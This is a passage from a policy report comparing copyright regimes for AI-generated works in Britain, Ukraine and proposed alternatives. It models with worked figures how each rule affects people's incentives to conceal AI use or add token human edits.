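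Some respondents disagreed. About a third described how removal would affect their own organisation, and 41 per cent of them expected some harm. The most common written comment was that removal would cause confusion and that reform might be better.

In March 2026 the government reported minimal evidence that anyone actively uses the protection or that it affects creativity and innovation. It proposed to remove section 9(3) unless evidence of its value emerges, and to keep monitoring its use in the meantime. Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* (2026) concluded that removal looked likely but the government had deferred the decision.

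A right may be useful even if it leads to few lawsuits, since owners may license their work without going to court. The consultation is better evidence because it asked owners directly whether they relied on the protection. The government also pointed out that the United States and China attract more AI investment without an equivalent rule. This shows that investment does not require such a rule, but the two countries differ from Britain in too many other ways for the comparison to measure the rule's effect.

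Removing section 9(3) would leave AI-generated music and video with some protection. British law gives the producers of films and sound recordings a separate copyright that does not depend on human creativity. This copyright would stop people from copying a generated song's recording, but not from performing the tune and selling their own version. Sellers of generated text and images would lose the most, and those works are usually the cheapest to make.

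### Ukraine's separate right

Since 1 January 2023, Ukraine has had a *sui generis* right (one of its own kind) for machine output. It covers objects that a computer program generates without a person's direct participation, provided that they differ from existing similar objects (Shtefan, 2025, *Sui Generis Protection of AI-Generated Outputs in Ukraine*). The right arises automatically and gives the owner the same economic control as a copyright owner for 25 years. It does not include moral rights, which protect an author's personal connection to a work.

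This arrangement reserves copyright for human work but still gives people who disclose their AI use something to sell. Few generated pictures will earn much after 25 years, so a producer who admits to using AI should lose very little. That ought to reduce concealment almost as much as the British rule does.

Ukraine's law makes it less attractive to admit that AI made a work. The IPKat's *Ukrainian IP Office registers works incorporating AI-generated content* (2024) notes that the right is valid only if the program lawfully used any existing works it drew on, including its training material. A person who types a prompt cannot show this, and Ukraine's exception for automated analysis of copyrighted works covers only research. Someone who claims to have made the picture themselves avoids the question.

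The law also lists both the program's copyright holder and its lawful users as possible owners. A contract can settle which of them owns the output, but a user whose contract gives ownership to the developer gains nothing from being honest about how the output was made.

Full copyright may be easy to claim in place of Ukraine's new right for AI outputs. According to a legal guide from Chambers, a person who makes a substantial creative contribution by prompting or editing gets ordinary Ukrainian copyright, which lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. Most people who generate a picture have typed a prompt, so they have a reason to call their prompting creative and ignore the new right.

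In a few cases, Ukrainian law even gives employers a reason to falsely credit a machine with a person's work. Copyright there excludes routine news reports and simple databases such as bus timetables. Shtefan points out that the new right has no such exclusions, so a timetable would have an owner if an AI system compiled it but not if a clerk did.

*Artificial Intelligence and Sui Generis Right*, an article about the draft law, argued that only the protection of substantial investment could justify such a right. The law as passed requires no investment. Shtefan contrasts The Next Rembrandt, a 2016 project in which a team spent 18 months producing one portrait in the painter's style, with current systems that can generate hundreds of objects a minute. The law protects the portrait and each of those objects for the same 25 years.

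Reported registrations of AI works in Ukraine don't show how much people use the new right, because the country's intellectual property office has no procedure for registering it, according to The IPKat. In September 2024 the office announced that it had registered a book of images called "Easter cards", a children's book and a poetry book, all containing AI-generated pictures. The editor of "Easter cards" registered copyright in the collection, much as Kris Kashtanova did for the arrangement of *Zarya of the Dawn*.

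Shtefan found no case applying the right. Mamunya, Prokhorova and colleagues (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, report no landmark Ukrainian copyright decision on AI. Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025* (2025) says that authors have begun to disclose AI-generated content in their works. This is what one would expect if the right gave authors less to lose by disclosing it, but the guide links the change to the principles of the European Union's AI Act. According to the IPKat, Ukraine will have to amend the law before it joins the Union, which has no such right.

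### A short right of lower strength

Many European countries already protect some investments that involve no author. The producer of a sound recording, for example, can stop people from copying it, whether it contains an orchestra or birdsong. Lawyers call such protections neighbouring rights because they sit beside copyright. In *Robot Creativity*, Senftleben and Buijtelaar (2020) explored a neighbouring right for AI output. They used the need for incentives to decide whether to grant protection and how far it should reach, and weighed that need against the benefit of a richer public domain.

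Dornis (2020), in *Artificial Creativity*, makes a fuller case for such a right. He argues that AI software is worth only what people can earn with it, so income from the output is part of the developer's reward. This is his reply to critics who say that developers already earn enough from their software and that owning its output would pay them twice. He would give the right to whoever controls the AI system, such as a studio that licenses the software, and not to the employee who uses it. The studio would then pay more for a system whose output it could own.

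Dornis wants the right to last significantly less than 25 years and considers the European Union's 15-year database right the closest parallel. Some respondents to the British consultation suggested terms of 2 to 10 years. Shtefan proposes that owners register each output for five years, renewable once for another five. She also favours letting anyone rework a generated picture freely, so that the owner could stop only literal copying.

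The length of the right determines how much copyright still encourages creators to conceal their use of AI. Suppose a picture's income falls by a fifth every year, and in any year without protection it earns half what it would with protection. The table shows what the creator with a skill of 0.7 would still gain by passing AI work off as human, before any penalty.

| Length of the right | Gain from hiding the AI |
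|---|---|
| No right | $210 |
| 2 years | $134 |
| 5 years | $69 |
| 10 years | $23 |
| 25 years | $1 |

These figures support Shtefan's concern that a two- or three-year right would leave producers with a reason to claim human authorship. They also depend on how quickly a work goes out of fashion. If a cartoon character earned the same amount every year for 40 years, a producer with a five-year right could still gain $184 by hiding the AI's role.

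If machine-made work carried even a modest right, a court could take that right away from a dishonest producer. Under the American rule, such work has no copyright to lose. Dornis proposes that owners should disclose the AI's role by the beginning of a lawsuit, and that anyone who lies should forfeit all rights in the work. With a five-year right, the creator in the example would earn $351 by being honest, $420 by lying successfully and $210 after forfeiting the right. Lying would pay only if the chance of discovery were below about one in three. But most copyright disputes never reach a courtroom, so the actual chance of discovery could be much lower.

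A five-year right in AI output would also reduce the value of a token human step. An edit with an 80 per cent chance of securing full copyright is worth $168 to this creator if the output would otherwise have no owner, but $55 if it would otherwise be covered by a five-year right.

A few years of protection would provide most of the incentive to invest that a long copyright does. If picture sellers' income followed the same pattern, a five-year right would raise the developer's income in the earlier example from $155 million to $176 million, about three-quarters of the way back to $182 million. The generated film that needed 100 days to recover its cost would have more than enough time.

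Registration could also discourage mass claims. A fee of $1 per work would add $10 million to the cost of claiming ten million pictures but would hardly matter to someone who had spent a month on one film. Shtefan's own reason for requiring registration is that owners also take on liability if an output infringes someone else's rights, so some people may prefer not to own what they generate.

A weaker right would still require somebody to distinguish machine work from human work. Six years after a picture appeared, a business that wanted to use it would have to know whether it was AI output whose right had expired or a human drawing with decades of copyright left. Shtefan would require owners to mark AI output with a circled "A", which would help if they complied. Dornis considers labels impractical for works such as music, so he prefers disclosure in court, but that would not help a business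 deciding whether to use the picture.

A more basic objection is that nobody has shown a need for the right. COMMUNIA's *Policy paper #22 against new exclusive rights for AI-generated outputs* says there is no evidence that the European Union should take these outputs out of the public domain. Shtefan, who wants to improve Ukraine's law rather than repeal it, also doubts the investment argument. She notes that generative AI attracted $25.2 billion in investment in 2023, nearly nine times as much as in 2022, while most countries did not protect its output. She also knows of no joint request for protection from AI developers or investors. The investment totals cover the whole industry, so there could still be a shortage of money for expensive works such as generated films.

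### No ownership, with proof of human authorship

Lawmakers could instead keep AI output unowned and make false claims of authorship harder. American law makes such claims easy, because a person accused of copying a registered work has to show that a machine made it. Under a stricter rule, the claimant would have to produce drafts, prompts or a record of edits showing how a person made the work. Some Chinese courts already reject claims over AI-generated pictures when the plaintiff cannot produce such records.

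Wang and Turner Lee (2025) recommend part of this approach in *AI and the visual arts*. They suggest stronger disclosure requirements and better detection, but also a possible new copyright category for work that people and AI make together.

Moving the burden of proof would weaken false claims even when nobody goes to court. A small business that received a $500 demand over a picture could refuse to pay until it saw the drafts. The public would keep free use of AI output, and nobody could claim millions of generated pictures. Token edits would also be less profitable. If having to keep records raised the cost of an edit from $50 to $80 and cut its chance of success from 80 to 30 per cent, it would cost more than the $63 it was worth to the creator with a skill of 0.7.

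Requiring plaintiffs to produce drafts would place much of the burden on honest creators. Suppose 1,000 people sue over copying and 100 of them hid the AI's role. If the requirement defeats 70 of those 100 but also one in ten of the honest plaintiffs, 90 honest people lose their cases. Keeping records also takes time, and in the worked example the extra time led half of those who worked by hand to switch to AI. Dishonest producers can fake drafts by asking an AI system for convincing early sketches.

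Strict non-ownership would have little effect on people who never enforce a copyright, such as an illustrator who sells each picture once to a client who dislikes AI. Labelling laws could affect those sellers. Strict non-ownership would also do nothing to encourage the rare work that is expensive to make but has little human content.

### The rules compared

In the table, "evidence" marks a cell based on what researchers, courts or officials have observed, and "reasoning" marks a prediction from the payoffs. The evidence covers prices, spending and use of the rules, since no study has compared how producers behave under different ownership rules.

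| Rule | Concealing the AI's role | Nominal human involvement | Investment in autonomous systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unowned, as in the United States | **Reasoning:** licensors gain most by hiding AI use | **Reasoning:** pays where a small edit makes the whole work hard to copy | **Evidence:** prices for AI art fell about 32 per cent after a court ruling, but developers still invested heavily |
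| Copyright for whoever arranged the work, as in Britain | **Reasoning:** only buyers' dislike and doubt about the law remain as motives | **Reasoning:** little need at home, but still useful for sales to America | **Evidence, weak:** the government found minimal sign of use or effect |
| Ukraine's 25-year right | **Evidence, weak:** some authors disclose AI content, perhaps for other reasons | **Reasoning:** continues, because creative prompting or editing can earn full copyright | **Evidence, weak:** no known case of anyone applying the right |
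| Short, registered right | **Reasoning:** falls, especially if liars forfeit the right | **Reasoning:** falls, because full copyright adds less | **Reasoning:** recovers most of the lost income |
| Unowned, with proof of human authorship | **Reasoning:** falls among people who enforce copyrights, but hardly among others | **Reasoning:** falls, unless producers can fake records cheaply | **Reasoning:** no gain, and expensive works with little human content stay exposed |
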